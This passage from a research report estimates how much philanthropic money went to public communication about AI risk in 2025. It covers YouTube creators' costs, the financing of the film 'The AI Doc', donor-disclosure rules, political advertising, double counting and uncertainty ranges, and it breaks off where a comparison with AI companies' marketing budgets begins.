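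Abramovitch thought Labenz's time was worth more than he was paid, and valued it at $250,000 a year. The $250,000 upper limit given earlier for donors' share of the podcast comes entirely from this valuation, so without it the podcast adds nothing to a philanthropic total.

Subtracting revenue makes sense when it comes from commercial advertisers. If the sponsor is a nonprofit such as ControlAI, its payment has to be added back. A channel that makes a profit should count as zero, not as a negative number, because its profit doesn't reduce what donors spent on other channels.

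Revenue can quickly replace donations when a channel does well. One maker of long videos reported in the discussion of the study that adverts earned them $4 to $7 per thousand views. The creator thought that, with sponsorship, a video with a million views could bring in $30,000 to $70,000. Two or three such videos would pay for everything Spartz had bought for Species.

Some podcasts also pay to promote their episodes. Trazzi suggested checking for paid promotion by comparing likes with views. An episode with 20,000 views and 50 likes has a ratio of 0.25%, which he says is 20 to 40 times too low for a video that people found on their own. He objected that if a show buys most of its views, its score mainly reflects the price of YouTube adverts.

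Abramovitch replied that promotion is another cost and named Cognitive Revolution as a show that pays for it. Buying views is a legitimate part of communication spending, so a total doesn't need to treat it differently. But this only works if creators include advertising when they report their costs, and a creator who thinks of "production" as cameras and editing could easily leave it out.

### Corrections to the study

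Trazzi also found that the study listed a cost of $500,000 for FLI's podcast but counted the 17 million views of FLI's whole YouTube channel. He counted only about 1 million views for the podcast. Around 12 million came from three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war, which probably had large budgets of their own.

He guessed that the $500,000 covered five years of the podcast at $100,000 a year. Abramovitch agreed that he had used the whole channel's views, and said that FLI hadn't replied to him and that the figures had a wide margin of error. Abramovitch didn't clear up what the $500,000 covers, but it can be left out of a philanthropic total anyway because FLI's accounts already include its podcast spending.

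Trazzi was annoyed because he had warned Abramovitch about missing data before publication and offered to help, without success. Chen answered that waiting for everyone's feedback would slow the project too much. He and Abramovitch were together putting about a quarter of one full-time job into it, and they preferred to publish early and take corrections in public. Chen hoped eventually to have a database that anyone could correct.

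Abramovitch promised to update the spreadsheet as creators sent him data. The published post includes Rational Animations' own total, but its appendix still listed $1 million for Miles after Miles had disputed that figure. Trazzi made his own version of the spreadsheet with different numbers. It is therefore best to check what a creator said in the comments before quoting their costs from the study.

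In a follow-up post, *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi also criticised the use of viewing time. A video by the channel Siliconversations urged viewers to email their political representatives and led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. Trazzi believes a video by Rational Animations and ControlAI produced far fewer emails from 1.4 million views. If donors mainly want viewers to act, the study's ranking could be badly wrong even if every cost in it is right.

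### Adding up the channels

The post and its comments explain the costs of seven of the channels, which add up to about $7.0 million. Rational Animations accounts for 63% of that. The sum combines periods ranging from three months to ten years and includes unpaid time, so the table converts it into a rough estimate of what donors paid for in 2025.

| Channel | Cost in the study | Period | Donor-funded in 2025, low | Donor-funded in 2025, high |
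|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational Animations | $4.40M | about 4 years | $1.03M | $1.15M |
| Robert Miles | $1.00M | about 10 years | $0 | $0.10M |
| Cognitive Revolution | $0.75M before revenue | 2 years | $0 | $0 |
| FLI podcast | $0.50M | perhaps 5 years | in FLI's accounts | in FLI's accounts |
| Species | $0.20M | about 1 year | $0 | $0.10M |
| AI in Context | $0.13M | one video | $0.27M | $0.33M |
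| Trazzi's TikTok clips | $0.02M | 3 months | $0.01M | $0.04M |
| Total | $7.00M | | $1.31M | $1.72M |

The high figure for Rational Animations assumes that the channel spent all its grants between November 2021, when Open Philanthropy first supported it, and September 2025. The low figure spreads the money until February 2026, when the two-year grant from 2024 runs out. Both assume even spending, which is doubtful for a growing studio. They also include the cost of videos on rationality and other subjects. The total should fall by about $0.1 million for every tenth of the budget spent on those videos.

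The high figure for Miles assumes that he received another $100,000 in 2025. The high figure for Species assumes that donors paid all the direct costs and that Spartz spent the money in 2025, though advertising income and his own savings could have covered some or all of those costs. The high figure for Trazzi assumes that his $2,000 a week continued until the end of December. Both figures for AI in Context include its two 2025 videos, but they use different rates for staff time.

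The grant databases already include much of this money. Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant covers all but about $0.3 million to $0.4 million of the amount for Rational Animations, and Open Philanthropy also funds 80,000 Hours. Adding $1.3 million to $1.7 million to a total built from grants would therefore count many of the same dollars twice.

### What the sample leaves out

The study also rates The AI Risk Network, The Inside View and Doom Debates, which are not among the seven channels. Projects like Doom Debates, a show about whether AI will cause human extinction, can be completely absent from grant lists. Its host, Liron Shapira, says in an appeal for the show that viewers provide almost all of its funding. Its fiscal sponsor is Manifund, a registered charity that accepts tax-deductible gifts on the show's behalf. These gifts count as philanthropy under the definition used here, even if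 each one is only $20.

In his follow-up, Trazzi names two creators missing from the study, Siliconversations and Suzy Shepherd. He believes Shepherd's film *Writing Doom*, which reached 500,000 views, cost less than $20,000 to make. Her $20,000 prize from FLI may have covered that, though perhaps not her time. Neither omission is likely to change the total by much, but there could be dozens of similar creators. Chen put the typical cost of a video on channels other than AI in Context at $10,000 to $20,000, so 50 missing videos would add $0.5 million to $1 million.

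The sample also favours channels that survived. One reader of the study noted that an evaluation of YouTube videos as a whole should include projects that collapsed or never found an audience. Donors paid for some of those projects too, but the people who made them are harder to find and have less reason to answer questions about money.

Some costs don't belong to a particular channel. Mox, a venue in San Francisco, planned a paid three-month fellowship for 20 video creators, and cited a return of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar as a reason for the programme. The announcement gives no budget, but paying 20 fellows for 13 weeks at Trazzi's rate of $2,000 a week would cost about $520,000, before rent and staff.

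Rational Animations now offers animation and scriptwriting to outside clients, which could make its future costs harder to interpret. The studio's total spending would then include client work, and a researcher would need to know which clients were nonprofits.

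## Films, advocacy groups and political advertising

YouTubers can usually say who paid them and how much. Funding is harder to trace for feature films with a Hollywood distributor and for groups that run election adverts, because much of it never appears in a grant list. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in US cinemas in March 2026, and its finances are mostly private. The Counterfactual calls it the AI safety field's biggest media project to date.

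### Who paid for The AI Doc

Producer Daniel Kwan says the film began when "a couple of guys from Silicon Valley" contacted him in 2023, in *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*, an interview on the website of the film's distributor, Focus Features. They were probably Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful uses of technology. In the center's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, Kwan recalls that Harris and Raskin got in touch soon after ChatGPT came out. Both men also appear in the film.

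None of this means the center paid for the film. FLI's $500,000 grant to the center was for policy work and messaging, so it isn't evidence that donors financed the film either.

The producers hoped to finish in about nine months but took two and a half years, and they interviewed more than 40 people on camera. That can't have been cheap, but the distributor's interview doesn't mention a budget or a financier. Screen Daily lists the production companies as Playgrounds, Cottage M and Fishbowl Films. Searching grant databases for those names could miss a donation, because donors who want a tax deduction normally give to a charity that acts as the film's fiscal sponsor. The grant record would then list the charity as the recipient instead of the film company.

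The only clear source of money for *The AI Doc* is commercial. Focus Features bought worldwide rights to the film in October 2024, according to its Wikipedia article, and Focus's parent company, Universal, distributed it abroad. Focus bought the rights 15 months before the premiere, so it may have covered much of the production cost in 2025. Whatever Focus paid was an investment and doesn't belong in a philanthropic total.

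If a foundation also put money into the film, whether that money counts as philanthropic spending depends on whether the foundation could get it back. A $1 million contribution in return for a share of the profits is an investment and doesn't count, even if the film loses every dollar. A $1 million grant counts in full, even if the film later makes money, unless the producers repay it. Telling which it was requires the contracts, so the film's entry for 2025 should be "unknown", not zero.

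Nonprofits did spend something on promoting the film. In its March newsletter, MIRI (2026) urged readers to buy tickets for the opening weekend and said it might help pay for anyone who wanted to buy out a cinema. It said it had no part in the production. The Center for Humane Technology wrote a discussion guide and used the release to recruit people to its own campaign, The Human Movement (*“The AI Doc” Opens Friday*). Neither organisation gave a cost. Most of this spending would fall in their 2026 accounts, which probably won't show it separately.

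Whether the film is mainly about AI's dangers is debatable. It discusses human extinction but also possible cures for cancer, and Raskin thinks optimists will recognise their own view in it. Screen Daily's reviewer complained that it was so evenhanded that it lacked a perspective. Still, Kwan wanted viewers to leave certain that "the default path we're on is not the one we want". This aim probably makes the film AI risk communication, though someone using a strict definition could reasonably exclude it.

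### Why the box office doesn't reveal the cost

The Numbers' *The AI Doc* lists US earnings of $1,271,825 for the film after 14 days. The Counterfactual wrongly gives the four-day figure, $713,480, as the US total. The 14-day figure is 78% higher, which is about 114,000 tickets instead of 64,000 at the ticket price The Counterfactual used. Earnings still fell quickly, with the second weekend bringing in 61% less than the first.

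Even the correct figure is almost no help in estimating what anyone spent. Cinemas keep a large part of each ticket, often around half, and the distributor takes its share before any money reaches the producers. A film that cost $500,000 and one that cost $10 million could both make $1.27 million in ticket sales. Opening in 786 cinemas also requires advertising, which Focus would have paid for whether or not people came.

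The box office total also leaves out other income, including from streaming. Moore (2026), in *Sundance Documentary ‘The AI Doc’*, reports that Netflix scheduled the film to stream in the US for ten months from 15 September 2026, under a deal that covers many Universal films. It would normally have streamed on Peacock for four months first.

A film's audience can be larger than its ticket sales indicate. Dartmouth College's computing institute held a free showing in May (Neukom Institute, *SCREENING + Panel*, 2026), which added viewers but no ticket sales. Ticket sales can also include donors' money, when a group buys out a cinema. If MIRI paid for 200 seats at about $11 each, the $2,200 would appear both as box office takings and as MIRI's spending. A philanthropic total should count it only as spending.

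Costs are much easier to find for small, grant-funded films. Trazzi, who also makes the TikTok clips discussed earlier, published accounts for his documentary about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. He planned to spend $55,000 over six weeks, but the film took 27 weeks and cost $157,000. Editing took about 45% of the money, and his own pay about 9%.

Donors gave Trazzi about $143,000, including $119,000 through his Manifund project and $20,000 from FLI. That is the most that can count as philanthropic spending, and some of it belongs to 2024, when he filmed. The most expensive months were February and March 2025, when seven professionals worked on the film full-time. It had only 20,000 YouTube views when he wrote his account, and he said he would set aside more for marketing next time. So a low production budget doesn't necessarily mean that a film is cheap to promote.

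### What donors have to disclose

The film's private contracts aren't unusual. US donors can also legally keep their names off public records when they pay for advocacy, under rules that depend on the type of organisation receiving the money.

| Route | What the public can see | Where to look | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Total income, spending, grants and political activity | Form 990 | Names of most donors |
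| Donor-advised fund | Grants made by the charity that runs the fund | That charity's Form 990, Schedule I | Which donor recommended each grant |
| Limited liability company (LLC) | Usually nothing about its gifts | The recipient's own disclosures, or election filings if it makes political gifts | Most gifts, and sometimes the owner's name |
| Super PAC | Donors of more than $200 a year, and payments for adverts | Federal Election Commission (FEC) | The original source, if the donor is another organisation |

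A 501(c)(4) is a tax-exempt group that can lobby without the limits that apply to charities. It can also do some election work, as long as that isn't its main activity. Its public tax return doesn't name its donors. If the group itself buys adverts for or against a federal candidate, it must report them to the FEC and name anyone who gave more than $200 to influence federal elections. Donors to its general work can stay anonymous.

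A donor to a donor-advised fund gives money to the charity that runs it, takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later. If someone puts in $2 million in 2023 and recommends a $500,000 grant to a film charity in 2025, the 2025 total should include $500,000. The tax return of the charity that runs the fund would show the grant but not who recommended it. Donor-advised funds can't pay for campaigns for candidates.

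An LLC is an ordinary company that a wealthy person can use for gifts, investments and political donations. Unlike a private foundation, it doesn't have to publish a list of its grants. Some philanthropists who use LLCs publish their grants anyway, so missing records are due to the donor's choice as much as to the law.

Super PACs have the strictest disclosure rules, but donors can avoid being named by giving to another group first. Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a 501(c)(4) for its general work, and the group later gives $1 million to a super PAC. The super PAC reports the group as its donor. A researcher who adds the two organisations' income together would count $2 million, although the original donor gave only $1 million.

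### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards, received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026. According to Capital Brief's *Anthropic donates USD20m to US political group backing AI regulation*, the group was founded in 2025 to counter Leading the Future, the super PAC network launched by executives from OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

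When Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million in July, it said that both gifts were only for public education and policy work and that neither could be used to influence an election. News reports had made the first gift sound like election money, as in Bloomberg Government's headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The group does back candidates. According to *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations* (Wilkins, 2026), the group planned to support 30 to 50 of them and launched adverts for Republicans on the day Anthropic announced the first gift.

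Money from other donors reduces the effect of that restriction. By the end of June the group had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so other donors supplied at least $60 million. If the group would have spent $15 million on public education anyway, it could use Anthropic's money for that and spend $15 million of other donations on candidates, where those donors allowed it.

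Routine public filings probably won't show the gift under Anthropic's name. Public First Action's 2026 tax return will include the money in its total contributions, but the public version won't identify donors. If the group keeps calendar-year accounts and takes the usual extension, that return isn't due until November 2027. FEC filings would show any money the group passed to its super PACs, but Anthropic's gifts weren't supposed to go to them. For now, the evidence for the $40 million is Anthropic's own announcements.

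It is unclear whether this counts as philanthropy. In its first announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that the policies it supports aren't for its own benefit, since they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. They include transparency rules for the most powerful AI models, limits on chip exports and targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic would have to follow the transparency rules too, so its argument has some merit.

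A transparency law could still burden Anthropic less than its less open rivals if Anthropic already publishes most of what the law would require. Chip export limits could also slow Chinese companies that compete with it. Neither point proves that Anthropic gave the money for commercial reasons, but it could benefit from its advocacy even if its motives were sincere. The July announcement also promotes Anthropic's policy framework as the strongest from any leading AI company, which makes the gift look partly like support for its own lobbying position.

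The definition used here excludes company donations, whatever their motive. Personal gifts to Public First Action could count, including those from Anthropic staff. That leaves at least $60 million of the June total to classify, with few donors named. All of these figures are from 2026 or include money raised that year, so they can't simply be added to a total for 2025.

### Tracing the adverts

A researcher can often find the adverts even if the donors stay anonymous. Public First Action is tied to three political committees: Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) mentioned only two super PACs in February, so a search based on that article could miss one.

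The first step is to download each committee's FEC reports, which list transfers from Public First Action, payments to advertising firms and, for adverts that support or oppose a candidate, the candidate's name. Super PACs must report large purchases of such adverts within 48 hours, or 24 hours close to an election, so the data appears much sooner than a tax return. Groups that work in state elections generally file with state agencies instead. State filings also matter for tracking industry spending, since The Counterfactual says Meta is spending $65 million to elect state officials who favour AI.

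Meta's advertising library covers Facebook and Instagram and gives a spending range for each political or social-issue advert, along with totals for each advertiser. Google publishes similar data for election adverts, including those on YouTube, but its US election category covers adverts about candidates, officeholders, parties and ballot measures. Google might therefore not publish the spending on a YouTube advert that warns superintelligent AI could kill everyone but features no politician. Meta's data could also omit such an advert if nobody classified it as being about a social issue.

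US television stations must post records of political adverts in public files kept by the Federal Communications Commission. The records cover many adverts about national legislation as well as candidates, and often show the price. Spending on sponsored videos is harder to trace. ControlAI paid SciShow's makers, not YouTube, so Google's advert library wouldn't show the payment.

Public First Action's $80 million shows how the records can be combined. Anthropic's $20 million can't go to candidates, so only the other $60 million or more of the June total could. To use invented figures, suppose the three committees report receiving $35 million from Public First Action and spending $25 million on candidate adverts, and the advertising libraries show $4 million of issue adverts that Public First Action bought itself.

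The records would then show $29 million of advertising, none of which would appear in an ordinary grant list. Adding the $35 million transfer would count money twice, because the transfer paid for the $25 million of adverts. The other $51 million of the $80 million could be unspent, or could have paid for staff, lobbying, polling or television adverts about legislation. A researcher could find some of the spending on television adverts in station files.

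### When a political advert counts

An advert counts towards the total only if it is mainly about the dangers of advanced AI, so the $29 million of adverts can't automatically be added. When Public First Action's co-founder Chris Stewart announced the $80 million, he named protecting children, defending workers and keeping advanced technology from China as goals. An advert about children using today's chatbots or about Chinese competition wouldn't count. An advert would count if it spent most of its 30 seconds on AI-made biological weapons and then asked viewers to support a safety law.

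Most candidate adverts also fail this test. But an advert counts if it is mainly about a senator's plan to stop companies building AI they can't control, even though its purpose is to win an election.

The same rule should apply to the industry's adverts. Bloomberg Government reported that Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million in 2026. Adverts about jobs or competition with China wouldn't count here either. But an advert from the same network that was mainly about AI escaping human control would pass the subject test, even if it presented lighter regulation as the solution.

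Political advertising would also have to be funded by philanthropy to count towards the total. Company money doesn't qualify, whichever side it supports. Personal donations are harder to classify, because an executive at OpenAI and a shareholder in Anthropic could each gain financially from the policies they support. Counting one as philanthropy and the other as self-interest would require evidence about their motives that election filings don't provide. A researcher could list personal political gifts separately and show the total with and without them.

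## Combining the records into a total for 2025

The funders and recipients covered so far publish different kinds of figures. Coefficient Giving lists what it promised, MIRI's auditors report what MIRI spent, and ControlAI gives view counts for its sponsored videos but no prices. Adding the dollar figures directly would mix promised money with money already spent.

| Record | What it measures | When 2025 figures arrive | Main gap |
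|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's grant lists | Commitments, by award date | Usually within months, but some entries are back-dated | Withheld grants, and what general support paid for |
| FLI's grants page | Commitments | July 2026 | About three quarters of FLI's grant money |
| Trace | Mostly commitments, plus guesses for whole funds | Continuously | Recipients of the guessed sums |
| Form 990 | Expenditure | About a year after the year ends | The subject of adverts and media contracts |
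| Audited accounts | Expenditure | About six months after the year ends, in FLI's case | What each broad row contains |
| Creators' own figures | Expenditure, sometimes with unpaid time | Whenever creators answer | Failed projects and people who don't reply |
| Election filings and advert libraries | Payments for adverts | Days to months | Sponsored videos and many adverts that name no politician |
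| UK small-company accounts | Reserves and staff numbers | Months after the year ends | Total spending |

The total below uses expenditure because commitments can be much larger than what funders have paid out. Manifund cites a September 2026 report that the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million of commitments across all its programmes, about four times the nearly $200 million it had paid out.

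Because tax returns arrive so late, the total relies on audited accounts where they exist.

### Precedents from AI safety and climate funding

Nobody appears to have published a total for AI risk communication. The YouTube study comes closest, but it covers only about ten channels and podcasts.

In *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), a contractor for the training programme MATS describes spending several weeks on a broader project to estimate the headcount and annual spending of every AI safety organisation, mostly from public information. MATS planned to publish the results later in 2026. The categories in the notes are research, policy, training and "other methods", so the results may not separate spending on communication either.

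The contractor also had trouble with organisations that do only some AI work. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers, puts perhaps 10–25% of its money and effort into AI risk. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) handles this by guessing what fraction of each group's staff works on AI safety. When a reader objected, the author conceded that some of the guesses might be too high.

Climate researchers have gone further and sorted grants by purpose. In *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, Nisbet (2018) compiled 2,502 US grants, worth $556.7 million, that 19 foundations made between 2011 and 2015. For most foundations, he searched for grants using subject terms such as "solar", "coal" and "carbon". He then assigned each grant one main focus, based on its description, the recipient's website and the foundation's description of the programme.

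Communication, media and mobilisation came to $151.5 million, or 27% of the money. Regrouping Nisbet's figures shows that this category is much broader than the definition used here.

| What the grants paid for | Amount | Share of all grants |
|---|---|---|
| Public education, strategic communications, news, film and arts | $60.4M | 11% |
| Public mobilisation and organising | $38.3M | 7% |
| Engaging particular groups, communication research, meetings and teaching | $40.3M | 7% |
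| Communication about fracking and the fossil fuel industry | $12.5M | 2% |
| Total | $151.5M | 27% |

The first row comes closest to media for the general public. The third row includes grants for engaging policymakers and business leaders, which wouldn't count here. So the same 2,502 grants could give a communication share of 11% or 27%, depending on how broadly the researcher defines communication.

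The money was also concentrated. The Skoll Global Threats Fund gave $20 million to one group, the Alliance for Climate Protection, which was 13% of all the communication money Nisbet found, so leaving out that one funder would have lowered the total noticeably. Documentaries and other multimedia about climate and renewable energy received only $850,000 over the five years.

ClimateWorks, a large US climate foundation, has published regular funding reports since 2020. One of them, *Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024), combines data from over 90 foundations with public records. It counts annual payments where possible, so a $50 million gift spread over ten years counts as $5 million a year. If a grant's length is unknown, the full amount is counted in the first year.

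Their "public engagement" category covers strategic communications, grassroots mobilisation and work with businesses. It received an average of roughly $380 million a year from 2019 to 2023, about 12% of foundation funding for climate mitigation. In the United States alone, the share was close to a fifth, nearer to Nisbet's 27%. The two studies cover different years, funders and categories, so the remaining gap doesn't mean either is wrong.

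Esmaeili and colleagues sensibly classified general support by the recipient's work. If a recipient worked on one sector, such as clean transport, they counted its general support under that sector. If it worked on several, they put the money in a separate "core" category. For AI, general support for a video studio would count as media, while general support for a mixed group would be listed separately as money that still needs an outreach share. However, Menon and Dooley (2026), in *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*, say that funders still label unrestricted grants so inconsistently that the true amount is hard to measure.

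Even with years of practice, these researchers take a long time to produce estimates, and their ranges are wide. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026*, published in June 2026, has full figures only up to 2024. It estimates that year's giving by foundations and individuals at $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion, with the top of the range 57% above the bottom.

The sorting method carries over from climate to AI better than the percentages do. Applied to the $566 million in Manifund's table, Nisbet's broad climate share would give $154 million for AI risk communication, and the narrower one would give $61 million. But climate funders were backing large advocacy groups and voter campaigns, whereas less than 1% of the money on Coefficient's 2025 lists was expressly for reaching an audience.

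### Counting each dollar once

Suppose a foundation gives $1 to a regranting fund, which passes it to a video maker, who spends it on editing. The dollar appears in the foundation's grant list, the fund's grant list and the video maker's accounts. Adding the three records gives $3, but the video maker spent only $1 on editing.

The simplest fix is to count the dollar where someone spends it on the work. A researcher who has only the two grant lists can add them and subtract the foundation's payment to the fund, which gives $2 − $1 = $1.

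In climate funding, for example, seven foundations gave ClimateWorks $428.4 million to redistribute. The Energy Foundation, which also regrants money, received $155.4 million, about half of it through ClimateWorks. A dollar could therefore go from the Packard Foundation to ClimateWorks, then to the Energy Foundation, and then to a campaign group.

Nisbet reported these block grants separately. Including them would have raised his total from $556.7 million to $1.14 billion and cut the communication share from 27% to 13%. (Not all of the extra money is double counting, since ClimateWorks also funds work outside the United States.)

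In AI safety, regranting by BlueDot makes almost no difference to a 2025 total but could matter a lot for 2026. BlueDot had made $9.15 million of grants by 1 November 2026, but Manifund found that only $12,012 of that came before 2026. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is harder to account for because, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, it helps administer Coefficient's grants, manages expenses for 26 research groups and also works on risks other than AI.

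The estimate below avoids most of this by starting from recipients' spending, so it leaves out Open Philanthropy's grant to Rational Animations and the Lightcone Foundation's gift to FLI.

### Estimating the grants nobody found

Statisticians can sometimes use two incomplete lists to estimate how many items are missing from both. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish are in the next.

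Suppose one researcher finds 20 grants for AI risk communication and another, working separately, finds 15. Six grants are on both lists. The first researcher found six of the second one's 15 grants, or 40%. If the first researcher also found 40% of all the grants that exist, the full number is 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50. In general:

*Full number ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m*

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of grants they share. Together the lists contain 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different grants, so about 21 of the estimated 50 are missing.

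The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a grant more likely to be on the other. That is rarely true, because both researchers will notice a large grant to a famous channel. Suppose there are 50 grants, 10 of them well known. Each researcher finds nine of the well-known grants and eight of the other 40, so each list has 17. By chance, the lists would share about eight well-known grants and two obscure ones. The formula then gives 17 × 17 ÷ 10, or about 29 grants instead of 50.

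The problem is worse when one list copies from another. Of the five similar databases that *Announcing Trace* mentions, Manifund uses two, Donations List and grantmaking.ai, as sources for Trace. If either were used as the second list, many grants would be on both lists only because Manifund imported them. That would inflate the overlap, and the formula would put the number of missing grants close to zero.

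Poor matching, by contrast, raises the estimate. For the same grant, one list might name a film-maker while the other names the charity that received the money on the film-maker's behalf. If the researchers in the first example fail to match two of their six shared grants, the estimate rises from 50 to 75.

A better pair would be a grant database and a list of creators who disclose their funders in their videos. Even then, the formula can't estimate grants that have no chance of appearing on either list, such as a private gift to someone who doesn't disclose it.

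It also estimates the number of missing grants but not their value. The 21 missing grants would be worth $0.6 million at the average size in grantmaking.ai's 2026 round, about $30,000, and $37 million at the average on Coefficient's 2025 lists. The smaller figure is more likely because large grants are easier to find, but a single big campaign grant could be worth more than the other 20 together.

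### Ranges for 2025

The ranges below are this report's own estimates. They use 2025 spending where it is available from financial accounts or creators, and one year's share of a grant where it isn't.

FLI's communications staff are included in its apportioned figures but not its narrow ones. MIRI's narrow count includes its outreach purchases, minus income from the book. Its apportioned figure ranges from $3.0 million, after removing a tenth for work with policymakers, to $4.9 million, which includes a share of overheads.

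The YouTube figures may understate the cost of AI in Context. *What's going on in video in AI Safety these days?* lists two full-time people on the video programme, as well as contractors. If both worked on it for all of 2025, they would have spent about 3,600 hours, compared with the 900 counted earlier for two videos. At the charity's higher hourly rate, the programme would have cost about $1.0 million instead of $0.33 million. The high apportioned figure includes the difference.

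Estimating the cost of ControlAI's sponsored videos also requires assuming a price. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports 1.6 million views for one paid collaboration in 2025, in addition to the 1.8 million for SciShow. One creator thought a long video could earn $30,000 to $70,000 per million views. At that rate, the two deals would have cost $0.1 million to $0.2 million. The rate may be too high because it includes advertising income as well as sponsorship, or too low because a famous channel might charge more.

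*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* adds two groups. The Alliance for Secure AI Action launched a "six-figure" advertising campaign in 2025, which could mean from $100,000 to just under $1 million. The apportioned count adds an assumed $150,000 for each of the group's nine staff, with half of their time going to public communication in the low case and all of it in the high case. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, has 34 employees and probably spends at least $20 million a year.

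That policy group goes into one row with BlueDot, FAR.AI's field-building programme and Global Shield. Together they account for roughly $34 million a year. None of them has a published outreach share, so the estimate uses MIRI's shares of 4% in 2022, before it made communication a priority, and 27% in 2024, after it had done so.

| Millions of dollars, 2025 | Narrow, low | Narrow, high | Apportioned, low | Apportioned, high |
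|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | 5.8 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 10.7 |
| MIRI | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| YouTube and TikTok channels | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 80,000 Hours' marketing grant | 0 | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Alliance for Secure AI Action | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| ControlAI's two sponsored videos | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Trazzi's SB 1047 film | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Tarbell's reporting grants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
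| Four policy and training groups | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 9.2 |
| Allowance for missing money | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Total | 9.1 | 20.6 | 14.0 | 37.0 |

The narrow count is therefore about $9 million to $21 million, and the apportioned count about $14 million to $37 million.

The allowance for missing money is based on assumptions, because no two lists are suitable for the two-list formula. The low figure assumes 50 unlisted videos at $10,000 each. The high figure assumes $20,000 each and adds one unlisted campaign grant of $3 million. The allowance may be too small. Rational Animations' costs were well above its public grants, there are no figures for ControlAI's staff and other creator deals, and any philanthropic money in *The AI Doc* is unknown.

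Counting whole organisations gives a total of roughly $60 million to $100 million. The low figure includes the full 2025 spending of FLI and MIRI, the money for the channels and the Alliance, and the 80,000 Hours marketing grant. The high figure also includes 80,000 Hours' $6.6 million of general support and all $34 million for the four policy and training groups. FLI's grants to others, many of them for research or policy, make up more than a quarter of even the high figure.

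Applied loosely, this count could bring in a large part of the $566 million in Manifund's table.

### Which assumptions matter most

The choice of count affects the total more than any individual figure does. Moving from the narrow count to the whole-organisation count adds about $50 million at the low end and $80 million at the high end, even though the amount of public communication stays the same.

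Within the apportioned count, the $23 million between the low and high totals comes mainly from a few rows.

| Assumption | Low | High | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outreach share of the four policy and training groups | 4% | 27% | $7.8M |
| How much of FLI's other media spending to add | None | All | $3.8M |
| Missing money | $0.5M | $4.0M | $3.5M |
| Share of 80,000 Hours' marketing that was about AI risk | None | All | $2.7M |
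| MIRI's overheads and work with policymakers | Only policy work removed | Only overheads added | $1.9M |
| Everything else | | | $3.3M |

Americans for Responsible Innovation accounts for more than half of the first row, but there is little evidence about its spending. Its budget is one contractor's estimate from spring 2026, which is nearly $600,000 per employee, about twice MIRI's figure. The estimate could be too high, or the group may buy a lot of outside services. If those include advertising, its outreach share could be above 27%. Some of its outreach is probably about other AI issues, which would lower its contribution to the total. Its 2025 accounts would narrow the apportioned range more than the budgets of another dozen YouTubers would.

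The low and high cases both count nearly all of FLI's $5.8 million marketing row as spending on AI risk, so the table doesn't list this assumption. If half of that money was spent on other subjects, every total falls by $2.9 million, and the low narrow figure drops by about a third, to $6.2 million. FLI could settle this by publishing a list of its 2025 campaigns with their costs.

Counting commitments instead of a year's spending would assign the full value of BlueDot's and FAR.AI's multi-year grants to 2025 and raise the high apportioned figure by about $5.5 million.

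The uncertain rows are unlikely to all be at their lowest values or all at their highest. If their errors were independent, the usual way of combining them (taking the square root of the sum of their squares) would narrow the apportioned range to about $20 million to $31 million. That range is probably too narrow, because the same judgement about what counts as "public" affects several rows, and a researcher who is generous with one group will tend to be generous with the others.

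## AI companies' marketing budgets as a comparison

Advocates who say AI companies badly outspend their side need a figure for what those companies spend on reaching the public. The philanthropic total for 2025 is about $14 million to $37 million by the apportioned count. Figures for the companies range from about $300 million, which is measured media spending by a small group of them, to nearly $6 billion, which is the sales and marketing expense of OpenAI alone.

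### How tracking firms estimate advertising

AI companies don't normally publish what they pay for a campaign, so tracking firms watch for the adverts and work out a likely cost. The firms keep parts of their methods private, but the basic calculation is simple:

*Estimated spending = number of times an advert appeared × estimated price of each appearance*

For television, a tracking firm typically uses software that recognises an advert from its picture or sound and logs the channel and time. The firm then applies a typical price for that slot. If an advert airs 400 times at an estimated $25,000 each, the estimate is $10 million. An advertiser that negotiated a 20% discount would have paid $8 million, but the firm might never learn of the discount.

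Online adverts are harder to count because two people who open the same app see different ones. Firms often collect data from a sample of users and scale it up. Suppose a panel of 10,000 people represents 200 million, and its members see an advert 2,000 times in total. Scaling up gives 40 million appearances, which would cost $400,000 at $10 per thousand. If the panel has too many programmers, who probably see more adverts for coding tools, the estimate of spending on those adverts will be too high.

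These calculations leave out marketing salaries and the cost of making the adverts. They also tend to miss spending on events and creators' sponsored videos.

### The published figures

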